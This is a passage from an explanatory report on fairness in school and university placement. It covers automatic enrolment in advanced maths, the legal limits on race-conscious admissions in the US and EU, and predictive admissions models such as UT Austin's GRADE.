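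The maths results are harder to interpret because the main change was from traditional remedial courses to the college-level course alone. The share of students who passed college maths that term rose slightly, from 9.1% to 11.0%, but the pass rate among those who enrolled in it fell from 68% to 46%. Only about a third of the students took any maths course, largely by their own choice, so the fall doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the new rules. Cullinan and colleagues suggest that corequisites might suit these students better than either remedial courses or the college-level course alone.

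MDRC's *Placement Matters* (2026) describes similar first-semester results from two Texas colleges, with a gain of 1.9 points in passing college maths, no clear change in English and 0.4 more college credits. These results add little independent support because the same two colleges supplied more than three-quarters of the students in the four-college analysis. Both reports cover only one semester, which is too short for students who began in remedial maths to reach the college-level course.

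## Automatic enrolment in advanced school courses

American schools start sorting students into maths courses years before college. Students who take Algebra I by eighth grade, at age 13 or 14, are on course for calculus in their last year of school, while those who take it a year later normally finish with precalculus. Traditionally, students enter the faster sequence because a teacher recommends them or a parent asks. Under automatic enrolment, a school district instead places every student above a stated test score in the advanced course unless the family declines.

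Automatic enrolment aims to treat students with equal achievement equally, and its rule ignores protected attributes. Researchers check this by comparing placement rates across groups among students with the same score. Measures of unwarranted disparity are similar, but they compare students who are equally likely to pass. Comparing students by score can't detect bias in the test itself.

Automatic enrolment removes the teacher's discretion and places eligible students in advanced courses even if their families do nothing. This default matters because not all families respond to an open invitation. Bajwa, Das and Hunter (2026), in *Advanced Coursework, Equitable Access, and the Enrollment Gap*, studied a district that opened an advanced English course to any middle school student who wanted it. At nearly every level of earlier achievement, poorer students signed up less often than richer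 ones, and the gap was widest among high scorers.

### State laws

At least seven states have introduced automatic enrolment, according to the Education Commission of the States. *Automatic Enrollment in Advanced Courses* (Plucker, Berg and Kuwayama, 2024) compares six of the laws. North Carolina's law covers maths students who reach the highest level on the state test. Washington's covers all subjects and applies to high school students who meet the state standard. Texas enrols students who score in the top 40% on the fifth-grade maths test, and Virginia also uses a relative standard, the top quarter. Colorado offers schools grants to adopt the policy, while the other five states require it.

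North Carolina publishes placement rates by race. In 2023–24, schools placed 94% of qualifying White students in advanced maths, 92% of qualifying Black and Hispanic students, and 88% of qualifying American Indian students, up from 78% a year earlier. Plucker and colleagues, who support the policy, acknowledge that some districts lag far behind. In autumn 2022, 20 of the 102 districts with usable figures placed fewer than three-quarters of their top scorers. The state doesn't report how many families opt out, so it is hard to tell whether the remaining gaps arise because parents decline or because schools don't offer the course.

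### Wake County's 70% rule

In 2010, Wake County in North Carolina began recommending accelerated maths to every middle school student with at least a 70% predicted chance of passing the state algebra exam. The prediction was based on the student's earlier state test scores, much as in the college placement formulas. Families knew the cutoff, but the software company that calculated the predictions didn't publish its model. About four in five students qualified, and the share of middle school students in accelerated maths rose from about 40% to nearly 70% within two years.

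The rule greatly reduced the role of income and race in placement. *Middle School Math Acceleration and Equitable Access to 8th Grade Algebra* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) compared students at the same school with the same predicted chance of passing. Before the rule, the share of middle school years spent in accelerated maths was 10.5 percentage points lower for low-income students than for richer students. Afterwards the gap was 2 to 3 points. The gap between Black and Hispanic students and their White and Asian classmates fell from 7.4 points to 1 or 2, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

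Overall gaps in access remained large, because low-income, Black and Hispanic students were more likely to fall below the cut point.

The rule also let researchers estimate how the faster courses affected students near the cut point. *Objective course placement and college readiness* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2017) used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just above 70% with otherwise almost identical students just below it. Qualifying raised the share who took pre-algebra in seventh grade by 24 percentage points, from about 12%. The researchers attributed any jump in later results at the cut point to the additional students taking pre-algebra.

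Of every 100 students whom the rule moved into pre-algebra, about 90 passed it, but only 11 earned an A or a B. Many then left the faster sequence:

| Course and grade | Still on the faster track, per 100 students moved up |
|---|---|
| Pre-algebra, 7th | 100 |
| Algebra I, 8th | 62 |
| Geometry, 9th | 41 |
| Algebra II, 10th | 24 |
| Precalculus, 11th | 14 |

The losses were very uneven. About 41% of students from richer families reached precalculus by eleventh grade, compared with about 5% of low-income students, which was indistinguishable from zero. A third of the girls reached it, but the rule had no detectable effect on boys. There was no clear difference by race, though the estimates for White and Asian students were imprecise. A rule that treated equally prepared students alike at age 12 still led to a large income gap four years later.

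The predictions were also too high for these students. They had about a 70% predicted chance of passing the algebra exam, but only about 40% of those who took it in eighth grade passed. Acceleration had no clear effect on their general maths scores, although the study was too small to rule out a sizeable gain or loss.

More encouragingly, by tenth grade acceleration had raised the share of students planning to attend a four-year college by about 25 percentage points, even though most accelerated students had already left the faster track. It isn't clear that the algebra itself was responsible, because accelerated students also had much stronger classmates and were in classes with about five more students.

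### Dallas and the choice of cut point

Dallas introduced automatic enrolment in 2019–20 for middle school students who met the state's grade-level standard. In maths, students who met the standard in fifth grade went into sixth-grade honours maths, which leads to Algebra I before high school.

In *Closing the Gaps*, Vargas Castaño, Antoine and Miller (2026) estimated the policy's effect by comparing Dallas with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other districts that matched Dallas before the policy began. Houston made up 39.5% of this "synthetic Dallas", San Antonio 28.2%, and two districts near Houston the rest. Early algebra enrolment in Dallas rose 11.7 percentage points relative to the synthetic control. The researchers repeated the calculation for each of the 46 other large Texas districts, as if it had adopted the policy, and none showed as large an increase.

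| Students | Met the cut point | Early algebra, before | Early algebra, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Hispanic | 54% | 23.4% | 37.2% |
| Black | 35% | 15.4% | 20.1% |

The gap between Hispanic and White students narrowed from 21 points to 13, and the synthetic control estimate of the policy's effect was a narrowing of 7.6 points. The gap between Black and White students widened from 29 points to 30.

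The first column of the table largely explains the difference. If Dallas had followed its rule perfectly, so that every student who met the standard took early algebra and nobody else did, the Hispanic–White gap would have been 16 points, smaller than before the policy. The Black–White gap would have been 35 points, larger than before. Automatic enrolment removes unequal treatment of equally prepared students but does not change differences in preparation. If those differences are bigger than the existing gap in enrolment, following the rule more closely widens the gap.

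A lower cut point would enrol more Black students. It would also enrol more students like those near the cut point in Wake County, who mostly earned Cs and Ds. A very high cut point, like North Carolina's, mainly helps top scorers whom teachers have overlooked. The choice of cut point therefore affects fairness as much as the decision to apply one rule to everyone.

Black students in Dallas also faced other obstacles. About 46% of them left the district before high school, compared with 32% of White students and 26% of Hispanic students. Among those who started in ordinary sixth-grade maths, 9% of Black students still reached early algebra, about half the rate of the other two groups. The data didn't identify honours classes, so the researchers inferred them from how many students in each class had met the standard. Vargas Castaño and colleagues mention unpublished district work suggesting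 that the Black–White gap may have started to narrow in later cohorts.

The 11.7-point estimate may partly reflect better preparation. The share of Dallas fifth-graders who met the maths standard rose from 32% before the policy to 50% after it, while the average for the other large districts rose from 43% to 54%. Some of the additional students might have taken early algebra without the policy.

### Washington State and the notification trial

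Washington's school districts adopted automatic enrolment at different times before the state made it compulsory. *Leveling Up*, by Li and Streich, describes a study of more than 70 early adopters. The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in other districts from the change in the early adopters. For example, if advanced enrolment rose by 8 percentage points in the early adopters and 3 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points.

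Vargas Castaño and colleagues report that automatic enrolment raised the chance of taking any advanced course by about 5 percentage points. In maths, it raised advanced enrolment by about 4 percentage points among students who met the standard, and by about 5 among those who were also from low-income families or underrepresented minorities. Average grades and on-time graduation stayed about the same.

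American Institutes for Research, which ran the study, has described the effect on gaps in two ways. *Examining Effects of Advanced Course Automatic Enrollment Policies and Automatic Notification Tools* reports especially large gains for Black, Hispanic and low-income students. But *Changes in Advanced Course Enrollment and Success* (2024) states that, among qualified students, those from other groups benefited more. It suggests that districts may have looked beyond test scores when deciding who qualified, so some of the narrowing of gaps may have come from this flexibility rather than from strict use of the scores.

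Districts also followed the policy loosely. *Understanding Student Enrollment in Advanced Courses*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that many eligible students did not take an advanced course and that some ineligible students did.

The policy had no significant effect on whether students went to college, what courses they took in their first year or whether they returned for a second. The institute suggests that automatic enrolment in grades 11 and 12 may come too late to change students' plans. This is consistent with the rise in college ambitions in Wake County, where acceleration began in seventh grade, although the study there measured intentions rather than attendance.

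A cheaper approach is to tell families that a student is ready and leave the choice to them. The American Institutes for Research tested this in a randomised trial with 110 schools in 44 districts. Its software screened all ninth-graders and notified students, families and counsellors when a student was ready for an advanced course. Overall, students in schools with the tool were no more likely to take an advanced course in tenth grade, although English learners were more likely to. Students were 22 to 24 percentage points more likely to plan an advanced course for eleventh grade, but the published summary doesn't include how many went on to take one. Washington's results suggest that changing the default increases enrolment more than sending a notice does, but no trial has compared the two.

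### Screening everyone and ranking within schools

Universal screening addresses the same problem in gifted programmes, which provide extra or separate teaching for high-ability students. Many schools test only the children whom teachers refer, so a child whose teacher overlooks them cannot qualify. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a district that began testing every child. Bajwa and colleagues put the resulting increase in low-income and minority representation at about 80%. Like automatic enrolment, screening helps only students who already meet the standard.

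Ranking students within their own school changes who qualifies. Suppose two schools each have 100 students, and 60 at the first and 20 at the second score above a statewide cut point. A statewide rule gives the first school 60 places and the second 20. If each school instead enrols its own top 40, the second school gains 20 places and the first loses 20. Percentage plans for university entry also rank students within their own school.

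This reduces racial gaps only to the extent that students of different races attend different schools. Within a mixed school, the higher-scoring group still gets more places. It also means that students with equal achievement are not treated equally, since a score that earns a place at one school may be too low at another. One argument for it is that a student who scores well at a school with fewer resources may have more potential than the score suggests. Another is that a school can teach a useful advanced class to its own strongest students even if few of them would qualify statewide.

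### Mixed-ability classes

A school can avoid the cut point by teaching everyone together. Whether this is fairer depends partly on whether separate classes harm the students in the lower one. Those students may have less experienced teachers who expect less of them, but teachers can also match lessons more closely to students' needs when a class has a narrower range of ability.

The best-known evidence for separate classes comes from an experiment in Kenyan primary schools by Esther Duflo, Pascaline Dupas and Michael Kremer, which compared classes grouped by earlier achievement with mixed ones. *Accelerating Opportunity* (Dee and Huffaker, 2026) cites it among several studies finding that such grouping can benefit students across the range of achievement. But the Kenyan pupils were all in the same grade and learning the same basic material, whereas an American ninth-grader in a remedial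 class takes a different course from her classmates in algebra and falls a year behind them in the math sequence.

In a test by Dee and Huffaker, a Californian high school district randomly assigned ninth-graders at or below grade level either to a mixed-level Algebra I class or to the usual courses, which for the weakest students meant remedial pre-algebra. Teachers of the mixed classes received extra planning time and training in teaching students of different levels.

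By eleventh grade, the students who would otherwise have taken the remedial class scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in maths, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. They also attended more often and were more likely to stay in the district. Their stronger classmates did no worse. These gains came even though the mixed classes had about six more students than the remedial ones.

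Earlier attempts to put all students in algebra often harmed the weakest, so the teachers' training may have been essential. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of mixing the classes. The mixed classes also excluded the top third of ninth-graders, who went straight to geometry or a higher course, so the results don't show how the strongest students would do in a fully mixed class.

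### Recommending courses in equal shares

Some universities use software to suggest courses to students. This software can steer groups toward different courses even when all courses are open to everyone, for example by rarely suggesting programming to women because few women took it in the past.

Polyzou, Kalantzi and Karypis (2021), in *FaiREO*, propose spreading each course's recommendations across groups in proportion to their numbers. Their condition for course *j* and group *p* is

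(recommendations of *j* to group *p*) / (all recommendations of *j*) ≈ *x*,

where *x* is normally the group's share of all students, though a department can choose another target. If women make up 30% of a department and the software recommends a programming course to 100 students, about 30 should be women. This is demographic parity applied to one course at a time, and unlike automatic enrolment it requires the software to know each student's group.

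Each student gets a fixed number of suggestions, so adding programming to a woman's list means removing a course with a higher predicted match. A second condition therefore requires each group's total match score to stay close to what it was without the fairness rule. The algorithm starts with a set of lists and keeps changing them to improve a combination of the two aims. In tests on University of Minnesota records and simulated students, it made the shares much more equal but somewhat lowered recommendation quality.

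That loss is hard to interpret. Polyzou and colleagues assume that the match scores are accurate, but they justify the fairness rule by pointing out that such software learns from past enrolment, which reflects stereotypes. If the scores understate how well programming courses suit women, some of the measured loss isn't real. Past records can't show whether they do, because of the selective labels problem.

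## Which attributes the law lets an admissions system use

In the United States, a university may not set separate cut points for applicants of different races, but it may favour poorer applicants. A private undergraduate college may also favour men or women under federal law, because Title IX, the main statute against sex discrimination in education, does not cover its admissions. European law imposes duties on anyone who builds or uses AI to decide admission or placement.

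### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The closest fairness criterion is a blind rule, which doesn't use the attribute, but a school still breaks the law if it picks such a rule in order to keep a group out.

Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers education, a rule that disadvantages one group must pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Courts usually start by comparing how groups fare, much as demographic parity does. Deciding whether the rule is justified is closer to measuring unwarranted disparity, since a gap is easier to defend if it disappears among students who are equally likely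 to succeed.

In the example of 200 students, the college placed 56% of group A and 44% of group B. American employment regulators treat it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's, and here the ratio is 0.79. The college could defend its score by showing that it predicts passing and that no equally good alternative has a smaller gap. If that defence failed, the quickest fix would be to lower the cut point for group B, but this is direct discrimination where the groups are racial.

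The Supreme Court dealt with this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had far outscored Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Court ruled that discarding the results for this reason was itself disparate treatment, unless the city had strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

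The two ideas don't always conflict. A college can also replace the score for everyone, as the New York community colleges did with their race-blind placement formulas. These formulas reduced unwarranted disparity at the one college where Bergman and colleagues could measure it. It is still disputed whether a school may choose a neutral rule because of its expected effect on racial groups.

### What the Harvard ruling forbids

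The Supreme Court had long ago ruled out the kinds of racial preference that are easiest to program. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), it struck down a medical school's policy of reserving 16 of 100 places for minority students. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), it struck down a University of Michigan formula that gave every applicant from an underrepresented minority 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed admission. A university could still treat race as one "plus factor" when staff read each file as a whole, so the law gave more room to human discretion than to a formula that anyone could inspect.

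*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) effectively ended that exception too. *Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education* (Anderson, 2024), a report for the US Congress, explains the Court's reasoning. The Court found that goals such as training future leaders were too vague for judges to measure, and that neither Harvard nor the University of North Carolina could say when its preferences would end. It also held that the programmes disadvantaged some applicants because of race and assumed that students of one race think alike. The ruling binds public universities and, through Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, private universities that take federal money.

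Several of the methods described earlier would almost certainly fail under this ruling if a university applied them to race. Hardt and colleagues' separate cut points use the applicant's race to make the decision. So does the version of counterfactual fairness that compares each applicant with others of the same race. Checking a model's results by race afterwards is different, because the check doesn't decide who gets in.

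The Court let universities consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, provided they judge the applicant as an individual. A program that added points whenever an essay mentioned race would break this condition, while one that looked for perseverance in every essay, whatever its subject, would be more likely to meet it. Calleros warns in *Admissions and Access to Higher Education After SFFA v. Harvard* that some universities may overreact by ignoring valuable traits because they grew out of an applicant's experience of race.

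Universities may also weigh socioeconomic status, as JD Supra notes. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes*, a position paper by Tang, London and colleagues (2026), distinguishes protected attributes from conditions that people in one place share, such as school funding per pupil. A postcode is only a label for such conditions, because it cannot itself be improved. In the paper's simplified model of college admissions, race makes no difference to academic preparation among applicants from the same region. If that were true, a preference based on race alone would not help majority applicants from poor areas, even though their schooling had held them back as much as it had minority applicants from the same areas.

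Two other possible exceptions that would allow admissions to consider race are narrow. Earlier rulings let an institution remedy its own past discrimination, but Anderson notes that none of the universities in the Court's main admissions cases made that argument. Higher Education Today's *Is Race-Conscious Admissions Really Dead?* (2026) proposes building on *Richmond v. Croson*, a 1989 ruling about city contracts, to defend race-conscious admissions at particular institutions, but acknowledges that nobody has tested the idea. The Court also declined to rule on military academies, which have since stopped considering race.

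### Two models of the same applicants

The Harvard case also included a claim that the university marked Asian American applicants down relative to White ones. Each side hired an economist to analyse the same six years of admissions records. Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University, for the plaintiffs, found a penalty, while David Card of Berkeley, for Harvard, found no reliable evidence of one.

Each used a regression to test whether Asian American and White applicants with the same characteristics had the same chance of admission. They disagreed about which characteristics to hold constant, and mainly about whether to include the personal rating, a score Harvard's staff gave for qualities such as kindness, courage and leadership. Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings on average.

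Suppose two groups of 100 applicants have equally good grades, and a university admits half of the applicants with a high personal rating and a tenth of those with a low one.

| | High rating | Low rating | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 40 | 30 + 4 = 34 |
| Group B | 40 | 60 | 20 + 6 = 26 |

A regression that controls for the staff rating shows no discrimination, because applicants with the same rating have the same chance of admission in both groups. A regression that omits the rating shows a gap of eight percentage points between the groups. The first result is right if the ratings are accurate, but if staff underrated group B, controlling for the rating hides that discrimination by treating the biased ratings as a measure of qualifications.

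Arcidiacono left the personal rating out of his model because he believed race had influenced it. Applicants with strong academic and extracurricular records usually got better personal ratings, and Asian American applicants were strong on both, yet their personal ratings were lower. Card replied that the rating drew on essays, recommendations and interviews that the other variables didn't capture, so leaving it out could make real differences in those materials look like bias. He also objected to removing a rating on which Asian American applicants did worse while keeping those on which they did better.

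The economists also disagreed about whether to include recruited athletes, children of alumni and staff, and applicants on a special list kept by the dean. These applicants were about 5% of the pool but about 30% of those admitted. Arcidiacono excluded them because Harvard's large preferences for them could mask a penalty against everyone else. Card included them because they competed for the same seats.

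Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019. She accepted that some staff might have had a slight unconscious bias, but thought that most of the difference in personal ratings came from other sources, such as recommendation letters, or from real differences between applicants. The trial court in the North Carolina case also rejected all the claims (ACLU, 2023). The Supreme Court reversed both decisions without settling the statistical dispute. It relied partly on a different finding, that Harvard's consideration of race reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%. That figure measured the effect of Harvard's race-conscious policy as a whole, so it could be correct even if staff rated every Asian American applicant fairly.

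The personal rating doesn't explain the whole disagreement. In a 2022 article, Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom estimated that Asian Americans' admission rate would have been 19% higher without the penalty. Holding the personal rating constant removed less than half of the penalty. Their estimate also depended on other choices, including which applicants to count.

### Neutral rules chosen with race in mind

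Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped its entrance test in 2020. It reserved places for the top students at each public middle school and gave extra credit for circumstances such as low family income. Application readers didn't know applicants' race. A parents' group, the Coalition for TJ, sued, arguing that the school board had designed the policy to reduce the number of Asian American students.

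According to JD Supra's *The Race to Diversity in School*, Asian American applicants had previously received 65–75% of offers. Under the new policy they received 54.36%, while making up slightly less than half of applicants. To see what these shares imply, suppose that 490 of every 1,000 applicants are Asian American and that the school makes 200 offers:

| Share of offers to Asian Americans | Their chance of an offer | Other applicants' chance |
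|---|---|---|
| 70% (old policy) | 29% | 12% |
| 54.36% (new policy) | 22% | 18% |

In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), the Fourth Circuit compared the groups' success rates under the new policy. Asian American applicants still had the highest rate, so the court found no disparate impact on them. The vote was 2–1 (Education Week, 2023). In their petition to the Supreme Court, the parents (Coalition for TJ, 2023) instead compared the old policy with the new one and argued that both the number and the share of Asian Americans admitted had fallen substantially.

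A test that compares groups' success rates can miss deliberate harm, because a school could cut a successful group's chances on purpose and still pass as long as that group remained ahead. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar objection when he dissented from the Supreme Court's 2024 order declining to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. He called the appeals court's reasoning "patently incorrect and dangerous". But comparing a group's results with those under the old policy is also questionable, since almost any change to an unequal system would then look discriminatory.

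The Fourth Circuit also found that the board had no discriminatory purpose. Verdict's *Fourth Circuit High School Case from Virginia Offers Controversial and Seemingly Dubious* (2023) criticises the court's definition of disparate impact but points out that this second finding was enough to decide the case. A brief by Virginia and 20 Other States (2023) disputed the finding, saying that the board wanted racial balance. The states relied on the Harvard ruling's warning that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly."

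The same question arose over admissions to Boston's three exam schools. For 2021–22, the city suspended the entrance test and awarded most places by grades within each postcode area, starting with the poorest area. White and Asian American students' combined share of offers fell from 61% to 49%. The First Circuit upheld the plan in December 2023, partly because these students were still overrepresented, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Refusing to hear a case sets no national precedent, so the law is less settled outside the regions these two appeals courts cover.

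### Federal enforcement since 2025

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, not for disparate impact. The federal government therefore has a large influence on how rules against disparate impact are enforced in education. Federal agencies could still enforce their own regulations against policies with unjustified racial effects, and in the most serious cases could withdraw a university's funding.

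In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allowed. The Justice Department repealed its Title VI rules on disparate impact that December. An applicant who believes a university's scoring model disadvantages Black students without good reason now has fewer places to complain, unless there is evidence of intent.

The government has taken a stricter view of neutral rules meant to increase diversity. In 2023, the Justice and Education Departments advised universities that they could recruit in underserved communities and need not ignore race when doing so. In July 2025, the Justice Department issued guidance warning that a neutral criterion can be an unlawful proxy if an institution chooses it for its link to race. Under this interpretation, a university that compared several blind models and kept the one with the smallest racial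 gap could be at risk, especially if its records showed that it chose the model for that reason.

After a presidential memorandum in August 2025, the US Education Department created a survey called the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement. It collects figures from selective universities on applicants, admissions and enrolment by race and sex, along with grades and test scores. These figures can show whether groups with similar scores have different admission rates, but they leave out most of what staff learn from essays and recommendations. A gap in admission rates would therefore reopen the argument between Arcidiacono and Card without resolving it.

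In November 2026, Harmeet Dhillon, who had recently announced her resignation as head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, said staff were exploring ways to use AI on admissions data they had previously left to statisticians. She didn't name any tools, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026). She said she had opened more than 100 investigations into universities, and that dozens now sent in data every quarter. AI could search far more essays and staff comments than a team of statisticians, but someone would still have to decide whether a personal rating reflects a real qualification or bias.

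Universities can still resist the department's demands for admissions data. On 2 November 2026, a federal judge dismissed its lawsuit seeking Harvard's admissions records because the government hadn't met procedural requirements.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It treats a system as high-risk if it determines admission, assigns people to schools or assesses what level of education someone should receive. Examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* guidance include software that evaluates university applications and tools that recommend a beginner, intermediate or advanced class. A program can be exempt if it only sorts or translates application files, or if it reviews past admissions decisions without influencing them. Software that suggests university courses to school pupils based on their own preferences is outside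 the high-risk category.

These examples indicate how regulators may act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Tools that form project teams don't fit any of the descriptions well and are probably outside the high-risk category. The Act also excludes systems that only apply rules written entirely by people, such as a grade threshold for college maths. It is less clear whether the Act covers a simple regression.

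The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. A university using the system must assign competent staff to oversee it and tell applicants about its use. People affected can complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation of a decision, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, and most breaches by providers or users carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act requires providers to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't require equal selection rates or equal error rates, so providers must still rely on the older distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

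Finding that bias usually requires data on the groups concerned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, added Article 4a to allow the use of such data in exceptional cases. Providers of high-risk systems already had this permission, and the new article extends it to organisations that use those systems. A university can process ethnic or health data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must secure the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It can't share the data with other parties under this provision, which could prevent outside researchers from checking its work.

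Universities can use sex and family income in an audit under ordinary data-protection law, because neither is among the special categories that the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* covers. Article 4a permits data processing but doesn't create an exemption from discrimination law, so it doesn't authorise a lower cut point for an ethnic group.

The amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk education systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private university could therefore use an older system indefinitely without meeting these duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly, but a public university probably could do so only until that 2030 deadline.

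### Lawful quotas in India

Indian law takes almost the opposite approach to *Bakke*. Article 15 of the constitution bans discrimination on grounds including caste, religion and sex, but it also lets the state reserve university places for disadvantaged castes and tribes. A 2019 amendment, which India's Supreme Court upheld in 2022, also lets the state reserve places for poorer applicants outside those groups. An admissions program there may need an applicant's caste category to apply the law correctly, and one that ignores caste could deny applicants places reserved for them.

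## Admissions scores from predictive and language models

An admissions score can predict whether staff would admit an applicant or whether the applicant would do well at the university. Suppose 100 past applicants came from a little-known college and 100 from a famous one. Staff admitted 5 from the little-known college, all of whom graduated, and 50 from the famous one, of whom 40 graduated. A model fitted to past admissions decisions would score the next applicant from the little-known college at about 5% and the next from the famous college at about 50%. A model fitted to the admitted students' graduation outcomes would score the same two applicants at 100% and 80%.

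The model that predicts staff decisions copies whatever staff did, including any unfounded preference for famous colleges, and testing it against those same decisions won't reveal the problem. The model that predicts graduation can correct the preference, but here it probably overcorrects, because the five admitted students were presumably the strongest of their hundred and the other 95 would not all have graduated. This is the selective labels problem again, which a model of decisions avoids because every applicant got a decision. A model of graduation also leaves out anything else the university values, and if poor teaching or hostility causes students from one group to leave, it will give that group's later applicants lower scores.

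### GRADE at the University of Texas

In 2013 the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using a model called GRADE to sort applicants to its doctoral programme. Reading every file at least twice would have taken an estimated 700 hours of faculty time a year. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, to the committee's decisions on 1,467 earlier applications. The inputs included grades, test scores, research area, the wording of recommendation letters and the applicant's previous university.

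GRADE measured a university's reputation partly by how the committee had treated its earlier applicants. The underlying estimate was

(α + admitted) / (α + β + admitted + refused),

where α and β give little-known universities a typical starting value. If α is 1 and β is 9, to take invented values, a university with no record starts at 10%. After ten refusals and no admissions it drops to 5%, and after five of each it rises to 30%. Each refusal therefore counts slightly against the next applicant from the same place. A second input was a list of "elite" and "good" universities that the department's own faculty had drawn up.

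In the 2013 round, GRADE put 27 of the 588 applicants in a top band, 148 in the middle and 413 at the bottom. Reviewers had to read only the middle band in full. For the others, they checked the score against information the model lacked, such as publications and awards, and did a full review if they disagreed with it. A check took about a fifth as long as a full review, and the total review time fell from an estimated 549 hours to 145.

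GRADE matched the committee's final decision for 87.1% of applicants, but a rule that refused everyone would have matched 84.4%. Reviewers saw GRADE's scores before the final decision, which may have raised the agreement. The model was much better at identifying applicants the committee would refuse than those it would admit. Identifying likely refusals saves time, but it doesn't show that the refused applicants would have done badly.

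Waters and Miikkulainen also tried gender, ethnicity and national origin as inputs. All three got zero weight, and they inferred that the department admitted students on academic merit. The zero weights don't support that conclusion. Their method sets small weights to exactly zero, so a zero means only that an input added too little to the prediction once the others were in the model. If the committee undervalued universities that many Black applicants had attended, the reputation score would already contain that bias. The economists in the Harvard case disagreed over a similar problem with the personal rating.

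The department stopped using GRADE in "early 2020", according to Texas Standard, but announced this only that December, in reply to criticism on Twitter. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it acknowledged "the potential to encode bias into ML-based systems like GRADE". Inside Higher Ed reported that critics thought the department should never have used it. The 2013 evaluation didn't compare GRADE's errors between groups or follow the students through their degrees, so it couldn't establish whether the critics were right.

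### Whether race or sex should be an input

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that leaving race out of a model as a safeguard can do harm. They say a university that wants a fairer intake should still begin with the best available prediction of success, using race if that improves the prediction. It can then pursue fairness through how it uses the prediction, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group.

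Their argument depends on the same record predicting different outcomes in different groups. For example, school grades might be a better guide than test scores for Black applicants, because fewer of them have had test coaching. A blind model fitted mostly to White applicants might then give a Black applicant with high grades and a low test score a 50% chance of success when her real chance is 80%. It might give another, with low grades and a high test score, a 60% chance when his real chance is 50%. A university with one more place for a Black applicant would admit the second, who is less likely to succeed. Lowering the cut point wouldn't help, because the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

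*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) compares classes admitted using three different models, each with 14% of students ending up with a college grade average below 2.75. Black students make up 7% of the class under a race-blind model and 19% under a model that includes race. A third model, which first adjusts the data so that Black and White applicants have the same average on every school measure, gives 11%. The race-blind model placed some students who belonged in the safest tenth of applicants in the second-riskiest tenth.

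American universities can no longer use race in this way, though the argument applies equally to sex or family income. The gain also depends on how much the attribute adds to the other inputs. *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021) found that gender, minority status, financial need and whether a student's parents had been to college added almost nothing to predictions of which students would leave a large American public university within a year. Among online students, the better of the paper's two methods was right 75.8% of the time with these attributes and 75.6% without. Among students on campus, it was right 83.9% of the time either way. The gaps in error rates between groups didn't change significantly.

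Including the attributes changed the ranking of the 6,939 online students slightly. Those with high financial need moved an average of 60 places towards the low-risk end, and the rest moved an average of 105 places the other way. This suggests that the model without them had slightly overestimated the risk for poorer students with a given record. But Yu and colleagues' models already included first-term college grades, which no admissions office has, so background might add more to a prediction made before a student arrives.

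### Removing race from a ranking model

Race can matter far more in a model of past admissions decisions, because it helps predict whom the university preferred. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims proposed using such a model to sort applications when many universities stopped requiring test scores. *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) then tested what would happen if a university removed race from the model.

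The researchers had 59,833 applications to a highly selective, engineering-focused American university. They trained a model on three years of decisions and used it to rank the fourth year's 15,540 applicants. The top fifth formed a pool for staff to review first. The researchers assume that this order matters because the class may fill up before staff reach equally good applicants further down.

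| Share of the top pool | All data | Without race | Without race, sex, income or other background facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underrepresented minorities | 53% | 20% | 15% |
| Low-income applicants | 31% | 26% | 16% |
| First in the family to attend college | 27% | 26% | 11% |
| Applicants the university admitted or waitlisted | 47% | 49% | 46% |

After the researchers removed race, underrepresented minorities still made up a slightly larger share of the top pool than of all applicants, where they were 16%. The average test score in the pool rose from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, or about ten points on the SAT. Lee and colleagues conclude that removing race reduces diversity without meaningfully raising academic merit.

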